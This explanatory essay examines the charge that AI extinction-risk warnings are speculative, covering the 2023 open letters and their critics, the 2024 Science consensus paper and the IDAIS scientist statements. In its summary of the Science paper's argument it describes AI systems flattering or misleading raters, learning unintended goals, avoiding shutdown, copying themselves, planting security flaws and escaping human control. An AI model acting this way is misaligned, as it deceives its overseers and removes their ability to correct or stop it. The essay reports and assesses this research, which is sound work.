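# Peer-reviewed consensus papers and the charge that AI risk claims are speculative

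## The charge of speculation and the turn to journals

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that future AI systems could do harm on a very large scale, up to an irreversible loss of human control and human extinction. In May 2024, a group of senior scientists called these dangers extreme risks in a paper in the journal *Science*. Other researchers object that such warnings are speculation. A speculative claim here is one that rests on argument about future systems rather than on observed cases or tested predictions. Such a claim may still be true, but the objection is that scientists normally ask for more than argument before they treat a danger as established.

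Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking were already making warnings of this kind in the 2010s, during the rise of deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI. The dispute reached the general public in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both sides argued over two open letters published that spring.

### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It gives its reasons briefly, in an opening sentence on "profound risks to society and humanity" and four rhetorical questions about propaganda,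 the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". It does not explain how a successor to GPT-4 would bring any of this about, or how likely it is. The letter has since collected 31,810 signatures.

The letter did cite sources. A note to its opening sentence lists twelve works: four books, five papers not published in a journal or at a conference, and three papers from conference proceedings or a magazine in the field. Some of them, such as Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argue at length for the danger of lost control, but readers had to look up those works to find the argument. For the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive" at general tasks, FLI cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a preprint on early experiments with the model.

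Within days, researchers behind two of the three papers from proceedings and magazines had objected to the letter. One of the papers was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", published in 2021, about the harms of large language models. Its authors contrasted their "peer-reviewed paper" with the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" in a statement that Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had studied how present-day AI could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war, also objected. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do that. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, answered that a citation claims a researcher's support for one sentence, not for the whole letter.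 That is a fair rule of citation, but it also means that the twelve works supported a sentence about profound risks in general, which few of the critics disputed, and that the call for a pause had no cited argument of its own.

The signatures are also hard to interpret as scientific agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign, and not all agreed with everything in it. Pranksters or opponents had also added false names before FLI tightened its checks. Gary Marcus, a prominent signatory, told his followers that he was "still a skeptic" who thought large language models were shallow and far from general intelligence, but he signed because he wanted the discussion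 to happen.

The second letter was much shorter. On 30 May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble, the center (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, says it aims to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. The letter contains no argument, references or estimate of probability. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a one-sentence format because more people could agree to it.

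The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offered the standing of its signatories in place of an argument. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, along with the two most cited computer scientists, writers of the standard textbooks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS checked each signature by email or personal contact, so the list is more reliable than FLI's was at first. The release describes this coalition as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but a list of names can't establish that. The statement is good evidence for a smaller claim that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, made to the *New York Times*, that people were wrong to believe there were only "a handful of doomers".

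Neither organisation presented its letter as a scientific paper, and no journal or outside referee assessed either text before release. But both organisations appealed to expertise, and critics judged them accordingly.

### What the critics objected to

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied to the March letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* pairs each of FLI's fears with a harm that they regarded as already present. It pairs floods of machine-made propaganda with people's habit of trusting what a chatbot tells them. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. The piece also pairs the end of all jobs with the shift of power from workers to companies, and what they called "sci-fi worries" about existential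 risk with the security holes in chatbots already on sale.

The pairs are not equally strong. On propaganda, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no prominent use of language models to write disinformation, although models good enough to do so had been freely available for some time. Loss of control is a prediction about systems that did not exist in 2023, so its absence that year was weak evidence either way.

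Others put the charge more bluntly. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution said, in a remark reprinted by VentureBeat, that FLI's hypotheticals were not "reasonably grounded in the reality of large machine learning models". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Sarah Myers West, who was managing director of a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, told ABC News that "a lot of this is more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023). Her reason was that the systems of the day worked much like applied statistics and had no capacity for deeper understanding.

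Andrew Ng responded more mildly in *Existential Risk?* (2023). He wrote that he still could not see how AI would lead to extinction, but that he felt obliged to keep an open mind because he respected signatories of the May statement such as Hinton and Bengio. He said he would ask people for their reasoning. The statement had given Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, a reason to look for the argument that AI could cause extinction, but it did not include that argument.

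The fullest reply of 2023 came from three academics at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, and a vice president at Google. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues granted that extinction by a rogue superintelligence was possible, but thought it very unlikely and dependent on "dubious assumptions". They considered the ways one species has wiped out another: competing for resources, hunting, or altering the environment. They pointed out that AI systems get their electricity, chips and networks from people. A system that could do without people would need a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, and people could notice the danger and intervene at each step towards one.

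Richards and colleagues then addressed the reply that so large a loss deserves attention however small its probability. The expected loss from an outcome is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, and extinction outranks every lesser problem. They compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Their objection works against anyone who reasons with infinities, but not against someone who thinks the probability is, say, five per cent. The dispute with that person is about the evidence for the number. The checkpoints are a forecast about future systems and how alert people will be, so they too are speculative in the sense given above.

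### Three different charges

"Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm," said Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker added that talk of hypothetical risks distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". These remarks are about motive and distraction, not evidence. Critics in 2023 often made three complaints together that need separate answers: that the claims were speculative, that they served the people who made them, and that they distracted from present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor made all three in a single opening paragraph.

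Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the charge of self-interest, arguing that the industry leaders who signed the May statement were also proposing regulations that would cement their own power. They may be right, but the claim about extinction could still be true. Motive does matter when readers have only someone's word to go on, so the charge did more damage to a list of signatures than it could do to a paper that explains its reasoning. The same charge can also be made against the other side. LeCun worked for Meta, whose leaders had not signed, and a Google employee co-wrote the Noema magazine essay on checkpoints.

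The distraction objection is that warnings about AI risk take regulators' and researchers' limited attention away from more urgent problems. A well-supported warning could do this as easily as a poorly supported one, so the objection is separate from the charge of speculation. Lazar and colleagues allowed that recent advances had perhaps raised the probability of a rogue system, but they still denied that the risk should be a global priority, arguing that other AI risks were as important and more urgent. Tegmark and Hendrycks both replied that society should deal with short-term and long-term risks together. To settle the matter, one would have to find out where attention and money went.

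This discussion is about the charge of speculation, which concerns the reasons for believing claims about AI risk, not who makes them or what else deserves attention. A better-argued document can answer the charge at least in part, and so can experiments.

### What a paper can add to a letter

A *joint statement* is a short text that multiple people sign. Open letters are one kind. In other cases, the signatories draft the text together at a meeting. A joint statement is evidence of its signatories' opinions. How much it adds to a claim's credibility depends on what they know, how independently they reached their view and how closely they read what they signed.

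A *preprint* is a paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it, usually on the arXiv server. Readers can check the argument and references themselves, but they have no assurance that someone without a stake in the paper has already done so.

*Peer review* is meant to give that assurance. Before a journal or conference accepts a manuscript, its editors send it to outside experts, often two or three, who look for errors, conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, and missed earlier work. The authors then revise the paper, or the editors reject it. Reviewers seldom repeat an experiment, and when a paper forecasts the behavior of systems that nobody has built, there is no experiment to repeat. They can judge only whether the reasoning is coherent and whether the sources support the claims drawn from them.

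A *consensus paper* sets out what its authors agree on. It is supposed to show that a position is not just one person's preoccupation, and it carries more weight when the authors come from different countries and disciplines and had disagreed beforehand. The paper alone is not evidence that their field agrees, because people who would have refused to sign are not on the author list. A consensus paper may or may not be peer-reviewed, since it can be a preprint, a journal article, or first one and then the other.

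The signatories took that last route. In October 2023 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) released *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which they called a "short consensus paper". At least seven of its 24 authors had signed the May statement, and Krueger was another author. Whether or not they meant it as a reply to the critics, it had much of what the letters lacked, including a sequence of reasons, more than sixty numbered references and a list of proposed measures. A sceptic like Ng could now point to the step he rejected. The references include reviewed papers, preprints and the "About" pages of AI companies. The authors answered the charge of distraction directly, writing that addressing present and emerging harms is "not a question of either/or", because the two often share mechanisms and solutions.

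The preprint came out on 24 October 2023. A week later the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which announced the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), closed meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. On 2 November the British government said it had commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science. *Science* published the preprint's successor, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), on 20 May 2024 as a Policy Forum, a short article on science and policy that may include opinion. Further IDAIS statements came from Beijing and Venice in 2024 and from Shanghai in July 2025. Bengio's report appeared in January 2025, and its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in February 2026. Other groups launched the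 Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and FLI released its Statement on Superintelligence that October. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, appeared in July 2026. In September 2026 the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from the civil-society groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, called for limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

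## The authors' case: the 2024 Science paper

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* makes an argument that readers can check, whereas the two letters of 2023 relied on trust in the people who signed them. Its 25 authors include Bengio, Hinton and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao, China's first Turing Award winner, as well as specialists in reinforcement learning, computer vision and computer security. Others come from outside computer science, such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before the paper appeared.

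"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that companies can afford to make AI far more capable than it was in 2024, and that there is no known reason for progress to stop at human level. Companies are also building systems that act on their own. The paper warns that such systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and that people may be unable to correct them or may already have given them too much control. The result could be an irreversible loss of control. Readers can check the support for each step in the version the authors posted, which includes all 95 references.

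### Room for further growth

The authors write that spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year, and that technology companies had enough cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. They cite Alphabet's annual report, which put the company's cash and short-term securities at $113.8 billion at the end of 2022. For comparison, they cite an outside estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive that the whole process cost more than $100 million. At $100 million a run, a thousandfold increase would cost $100 billion, or most of what Alphabet had. The range is therefore a reasonable estimate of what one such company could pay for if it were willing to spend nearly all its cash.

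The paper's two best-known figures are that AI chips had been getting 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. The chip figure comes from *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI found that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years, which is growth of about 1.39 times a year. That estimate is for calculations with 32-bit numbers. Chips designed for AI gain much of their speed by using shorter numbers, so the estimate may understate their progress.

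The algorithm figure is less secure. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold gain each year. But they studied only image classification, on a single well-known test. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, equivalent to a yearly gain between 8-fold and 1.4-fold. The *Science* authors applied the central estimate to AI training algorithms in general and left out the interval.

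Later estimates suggest that 2.5 was, if anything, too low. Epoch AI's more recent newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and thinks that much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

If spending, chips and algorithms all kept to the paper's rates, the effective computing power behind the leading models would grow about tenfold each year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5). The authors do not make this calculation, and they give no measure of how much more a system can do with ten times the computing power. They add that AI had begun to speed up its own development, since programmers, data collectors and chip designers were already using it, and they cite working systems as evidence.

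### Past human level, and acting alone

The authors' next premise is that there is "no fundamental reason" for progress to slow or halt at human-level abilities. They note that AI had already overtaken people at chess, poker and predicting how proteins fold. They add that AI systems can work faster than people, absorb more information and exchange it more quickly, and that a company can run millions of copies of one system.

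The examples show that human ability isn't a natural limit for machines, but each of these programs did one thing, so they don't show that a single system will outperform people at most kinds of work. The authors wrote that nobody knew how long the missing capabilities would take to develop, and asked readers only to "take seriously the possibility" of highly powerful general systems within that decade or the next.

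Their evidence that companies were trying to build autonomous systems is more direct. GPT-4 was not an autonomous system, but developers quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and operate software tools, including other AI models. The authors acknowledged that the systems of the day had limited autonomy, but their premise was about the direction of the industry's work, and a critic in 2024 would have had trouble denying it.

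### Two routes to unintended goals

Someone could give an autonomous system a harmful goal on purpose. The authors spend more time on how a well-meaning developer could do so by accident, and describe two ways it could happen.

One route is that the reward used in training fails to capture what the developer wants. Developers train many systems by scoring their behavior and adjusting them to score higher. If the score is the approval of human raters, a system can raise it by giving better answers, but also by flattering the raters or giving false answers that they find convincing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal misspecification and compares it to the difficulty of writing a law without loopholes. People who stand to gain from a loophole work hard to find one, and a more capable system would be better at finding them.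 For this route, the *Science* authors cite a paper that treats a reward as an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every case in advance.

A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. Training data never covers every situation, so the system can learn a goal that fits every case it has seen but differs from the intended one. For example, a game-playing agent might earn a reward for reaching a coin that is always at the far right of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behavior in training. If a designer then moves the coin, an agent that has learned "go right" will run past it, as competently as ever. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave several examples of this in real deep-learning systems. They also gave catastrophic examples, which they described as hypothetical.

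So both routes had examples in 2024, but only in small systems or with minor consequences. In their list of research problems, the authors write that future systems may seize control of their own reward or exploit weaknesses in a shutdown mechanism, but they admit that researchers had seen these failures "only in theory or lab experiments".

### Why people might not be able to intervene

The authors argue that people may not be able to contain an AI system with the wrong goal by switching it off. They note that computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection. A capable AI system, they say, could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself to servers around the world. It could insert security flaws into the code it helps to write and exploit them later. In an open conflict, it could use weapons, including biological ones.

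The authors argue that a system would use such strategies because they are useful for many different ends, and one of the works they cite for this is a mathematical proof. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, and one with three to choose from can expect 3/4. An agent with more options can therefore get more reward on average, whatever the rewards are for.

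Turner and colleagues turned this into a definition. The power of a state *s* is the average, over many possible reward functions *R*, of

(1 − γ)/γ × (V\*(s) − R(s)).

Here V\*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front turns the total into something like a reward per step. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything on the left plus something more. For any reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that makes right better. So more reward functions favor going right than left, because the agent has more options there. Shutdown leaves an agent with no options, so in many environments avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

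The proof is a reply to people who thought the worry came only from imagining machines as human. But it applies to optimal agents, which always find the best course of action, and trained neural networks are not optimal. It also counts all mathematically possible reward functions, whereas developers choose theirs. Turner and colleagues write that they "make no claims" about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. The *Science* authors cite the theorem alongside some tests of language models' behavior, and write that future systems "could use undesirable strategies".

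The Science paper also used "could" in its claim about self-copying, for which it cited Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents from language models and tested them on 12 tasks relevant to gaining resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that their tests were not good enough to rule out the next generation of models having all of these abilities.

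The authors' other route to loss of control requires no scheming by the AI. As AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries "might be forced to" use them widely and cut back on expensive human checking, because their rivals would otherwise outcompete them. Each organization would be acting sensibly, but together they would have given AI systems critical roles in society that are hard to take back. The journal's text, as quoted in the forum post *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, gives "efficiency" as the motive and omits the element of compulsion, but the argument still rests on ordinary incentives. The authors cite two earlier analyses of such risks but no data on how much human checking anyone had already given up.

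The paper concludes that without enough caution, people "may irreversibly lose control" of autonomous systems, harms such as cybercrime could escalate, and the result could be a large-scale loss of life and the marginalization or extinction of humanity. The three sentences stating this conclusion have no references and give no probability. The critics' charge of speculation fits this part best, because the paper offers less evidence for its larger claims. Still, the argument doesn't depend on every step. Rejecting the reasoning about power-seeking doesn't refute the claim that people will give control away, or vice versa.

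### What the authors asked for

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls for both more safety research and more regulation. It asks large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The money would go to problems such as checking the work of systems that can produce convincing falsehoods, understanding how models reach their decisions, and testing for dangerous abilities. The authors think larger models alone will not solve these problems, and they say they do not know whether research can solve them in time.

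They present the one-third share as comparable to spending on AI's capabilities, but they do not derive it from an estimate of what the research would cost. Their evidence of neglect is that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety. Part of the data comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, whose *The state of global AI safety research* put the share at 2% for 2017 to 2022, or about 30,000 articles. Prominent topics included algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the Georgetown researchers had deliberately defined safety broadly, beyond existential risk. The share of work on loss of control must have been smaller still, so the figure understates the neglect that the authors had most in mind.

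That share has since grown, at least at the main conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count posted on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to sort nearly 56,000 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. It counted fairness and explainability separately from safety. Safety papers rose from 1.5% of the total in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. The count leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety work appears, and it can't be compared directly with ETO's.

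On regulation, the authors ask for expert government bodies that can act quickly and have far more money than almost any current plan would give them. They want governments to protect whistleblowers, require incident reports and monitor the use of supercomputers. They say outside auditors should have on-site access from the start of a model's development, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers, and permission to train the model further to find out what it can do. They also want developers to be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

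"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" says that governments "must be prepared to" license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, restrict their autonomy in key roles, and halt their development and deployment if worrying capabilities appear. FLI's letter had demanded an immediate pause at every laboratory, whereas the *Science* paper asks governments to build the capacity to impose one and to use it if such capabilities appear.

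### Rules for people who disagree about the future

This conditional form is the paper's answer to the charge of speculation. The paper proposes three measures that depend on what AI systems turn out to be able to do, intended to be "politically feasible despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines".

An automatic trigger is a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a stated capability milestone. Strict requirements apply soon if progress is fast and relax if it slows. Someone who expects AI to surpass human experts within five years and a sceptic who thinks it will take a century would never agree on a date for strict rules, but they could agree today on what should happen if a system proves able to break into well-defended computer networks. The sceptic expects the rule to go unused for decades and to impose very little burden in the meantime.

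A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. It places the burden of proof on the developer. Companies already write safety cases for aircraft, medical devices and defense software. In the authors' version, a developer would identify the hazards, describe the protections against them, and show that the system will not cross red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviors it must never have or show. The claims must be falsifiable. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, have independent experts examine the case, and hold the developer liable if its claims later proved false.

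The authors also point out that it is easier to show that a system is safe when it can't do very much. A developer whose model cannot plan an attack or copy itself only has to demonstrate that. If the sceptics are right about the limits of AI, safety cases will stay short and easy to produce.

If-then commitments are meant to fill the gap until there are laws. A company promises to take a specific safety measure if it finds a specific red-line capability in one of its models. For example, it might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until it has safeguards that outside testers cannot get around. The authors wanted such promises to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny. A sceptic can support them without conceding that existing models are catastrophically dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*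 (September 2024) accepts that even the most powerful models of the day could not yet pose catastrophic risks, and recommends the commitments because that might change quickly.

Some companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, before the paper came out. Sixteen companies promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to that month's update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

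The conditional approach removes much of the dispute, but not all of it. Someone has to decide which capabilities should trigger which rules, and that requires a theory of how harm would occur. The triggers also rely on tests, and the authors say that tests can show that a dangerous capability is present but cannot reliably show that it is absent. They therefore ask for "large safety margins", and people who disagree about the danger will disagree about how large these should be. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, April 2024) had already raised a harder version of this problem, arguing that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely. Bengio, Hadfield and Russell co-wrote both articles.

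Other demands, such as the one-third share of research budgets and the audits from the start of development, would apply immediately, however slowly AI advanced. The paper justifies them by arguing that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. It gives no figures for the harm in either case, so a reader who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to accept the comparison.

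### Interests, and the presentation before Seoul

Most of this paper's authors worked at universities, and none was among the company heads whose signatures had drawn the charge of self-interest in 2023. Several declared ties to industry. Jeff Clune was an adviser to Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan took a post there after co-writing the manuscript. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, while Pieter Abbeel, Trevor Darrell and Dawn Song helped to found or run smaller companies. Others had ties to policy work. David Krueger had been a research director for the British government's AI task force and sat on the board of the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit.

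These interests would not all lead the authors to favour the same policies. The strictest rules would fall on the few companies with the most powerful models, including the two that Clune, Dragan and Hadfield had worked with or advised. The authors also asked governments to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, which would suit professors and most start-ups.

The paper came out the day before the AI summit in Seoul opened, and the authors' institutions used the timing to publicize it. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* described the article as the first time that such a large, international group of experts had agreed on priorities for policymakers. Philip Torr, an Oxford co-author, called for a move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". The release also compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10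 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The Toronto-based Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) noted that five of the 25 authors were from the institute, and its president said that he would be in South Korea when the recommendations were under discussion.

Stuart Russell appealed to the paper's standing, saying in the Oxford release, "This is a consensus paper by leading experts." He stressed that it called for government regulation rather than voluntary codes written by industry, and added that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies did. Clune addressed the charge of speculation. He said people had to prepare for risks that "may seem like science fiction", and recalled that spaceflight, nuclear weapons and the internet had all gone from fiction to fact within years. His examples show that strange-sounding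 forecasts can come true, but many others never did, and he gave no way to tell them apart.

The publicity was also less careful than the paper. The paper said that unchecked progress "could culminate" in extinction, while the University of Oxford's press release said there was "a very real chance" that it could. The paper wanted developers to show that risks were within acceptable limits, but the press release said they would have to show that their systems "cannot cause harm", a standard that no aircraft or medicine could meet.

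## The case for joint statements: the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four of the people who wrote the *Science* paper also convened the closed meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua University. The participants have met five times since October 2023 and ended each meeting with a joint statement on the dangers of advanced AI. The statements are short and contain little argument, much like the open letters of 2023. Their backers value them because the signatories come from countries whose governments are competing over AI.

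### Why agreement between rivals might count for more

In 2023, critics accused company heads of self-interest, and the same charge could be made against scientists from a single country. An American scientist might exaggerate the danger to justify keeping advanced chips from China, and a Chinese scientist might exaggerate it to slow down American companies that were ahead. Neither motive explains why both would sign the same text, because each side has a reason to refuse a measure that helps the other at its expense.

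This argument applies only to motives that the signatories don't share. Safety researchers in both countries would benefit from more safety funding, and the first two statements repeat the demand for a third of research budgets. The signatures are also not independent. Physicists trust a measurement more when two laboratories get the same result separately, but the IDAIS participants talked for days and then wrote the text together. Their signatures show that people with different political loyalties could accept the same words.

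Supporters cite the Pugwash movement against nuclear war as a precedent. Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, recalls that Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called in 1955 for scientists from East and West to meet as human beings rather than as members of nations. About thirty attended the first conference, in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels hopes that "disinterested scientists" who know AI from the inside can now counter the ambitions of companies and governments. He is also a backer of IDAIS, as a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted its third meeting.

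Pugwash is a good precedent for scientists opening a channel between hostile governments, but a poor one for establishing that a danger exists. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, so nobody at Pugwash had to prove what they could do. The IDAIS signatories have to persuade governments to cooperate against a danger that many people still doubt.

### How a meeting works

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Ditchley Foundation and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, were partners in the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded as a project of FAR.AI, has hosted the meetings since then. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Its co-hosts have been the Beijing Academy of AI, the Berggruen Institute in Venice, two research institutes in Shanghai (one of them led by Yao) and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

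In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day discussing research and possible regulations, and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), adds that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organizers may have brought a draft, since one day is a short time to agree on a list of red lines and a plan for enforcing them.

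The Venice meeting followed a similar order, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), also from FAR.AI. Participants wrote the statement in the first half, and policy experts and former heads of state then joined them to hear it. One of these guests, former Irish president Mary Robinson, also signed it, apparently after most of the drafting was over. Still, many IDAIS signatories could argue over the wording, whereas most people who signed FLI's letter saw only a finished text.

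IDAIS publishes the final texts of its statements, lists of signatories and short summaries of the meetings. It does not publish drafts, minutes or the names of people who attended but declined to sign, so readers can't tell what the participants disagreed about. No outside expert reviews a statement before its release.

Two published versions of the Venice text differ substantially, and neither explains why. The version Gardels printed calls for safety research funds that would eventually reach a third of AI research spending, but IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls only for "a significant fraction". Gardels's version would have developers show "a low probability of harm", while the IDAIS statement requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community.

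### Three statements about future dangers

CHAI released the first statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The scientists had met earlier that month at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Some press accounts, including Gardels's, confuse the two places.

The 19 signatories, four of whom worked in China, warned that uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". They said people could already easily get around the safety filters on AI models, and that the models were already producing convincing misinformation. They presented graver risks as possibilities. AI "may soon" be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, future systems "may escape human control altogether", and AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The text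 runs to fewer than 500 words and has no references, so readers don't learn why the signatories held these views.

The signatories were more specific about policy. They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centers. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately, though the signatories did not say what the red lines should be. They also called for a global network of safety research institutions and for countries to share advances in safety widely.

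They supplied a list five months later in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). About half of the signatories in Beijing worked in China. They proposed that no AI system should:

- be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and helped;
- take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence";
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
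- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The other four red lines depend on the one against deception, because a test for self-copying is worthless if the system can hide that ability. Some of the lines are easier to check than others. A tester can give a model access to a spare server and see whether it makes a working copy of itself. There is no comparable test for an "undue" increase in power, since a system that wins customers or earns money for its owner also gains some influence.

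The signatories acknowledged that researchers still had to turn the lines into usable tests, and wanted this done before there was a serious risk of a system crossing them. They put the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed that a country should lose access to global markets if its regulations failed an international audit.

In Venice, six months after the Beijing meeting, the scientists turned to how governments could enforce such limits. They called AI safety a "global public good", meaning roughly that every country benefits from it whoever pays, so each is tempted to let others pay. The phrase was already in the Ditchley Park statement, but in Venice they used it as the title of a statement with three proposals.

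For emergency preparedness, the signatories proposed that national safety authorities register models, report incidents, and agree on warning signs and contingency plans. Governments would do this regardless of when they expected advanced AI to arrive. For safety assurance, the signatories suggested early-warning thresholds. A model below them would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case and keep monitoring the system after release. An automatic check could shut the system down if it began operating in conditions its safety case had not covered.

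The proposal on verification was the most relevant to the rivalry between the signatories' countries, because neither the United States nor China is likely to restrict its own AI based only on the other's word. The scientists asked for research into audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips that might one day let one state check another's claims without learning its secrets.

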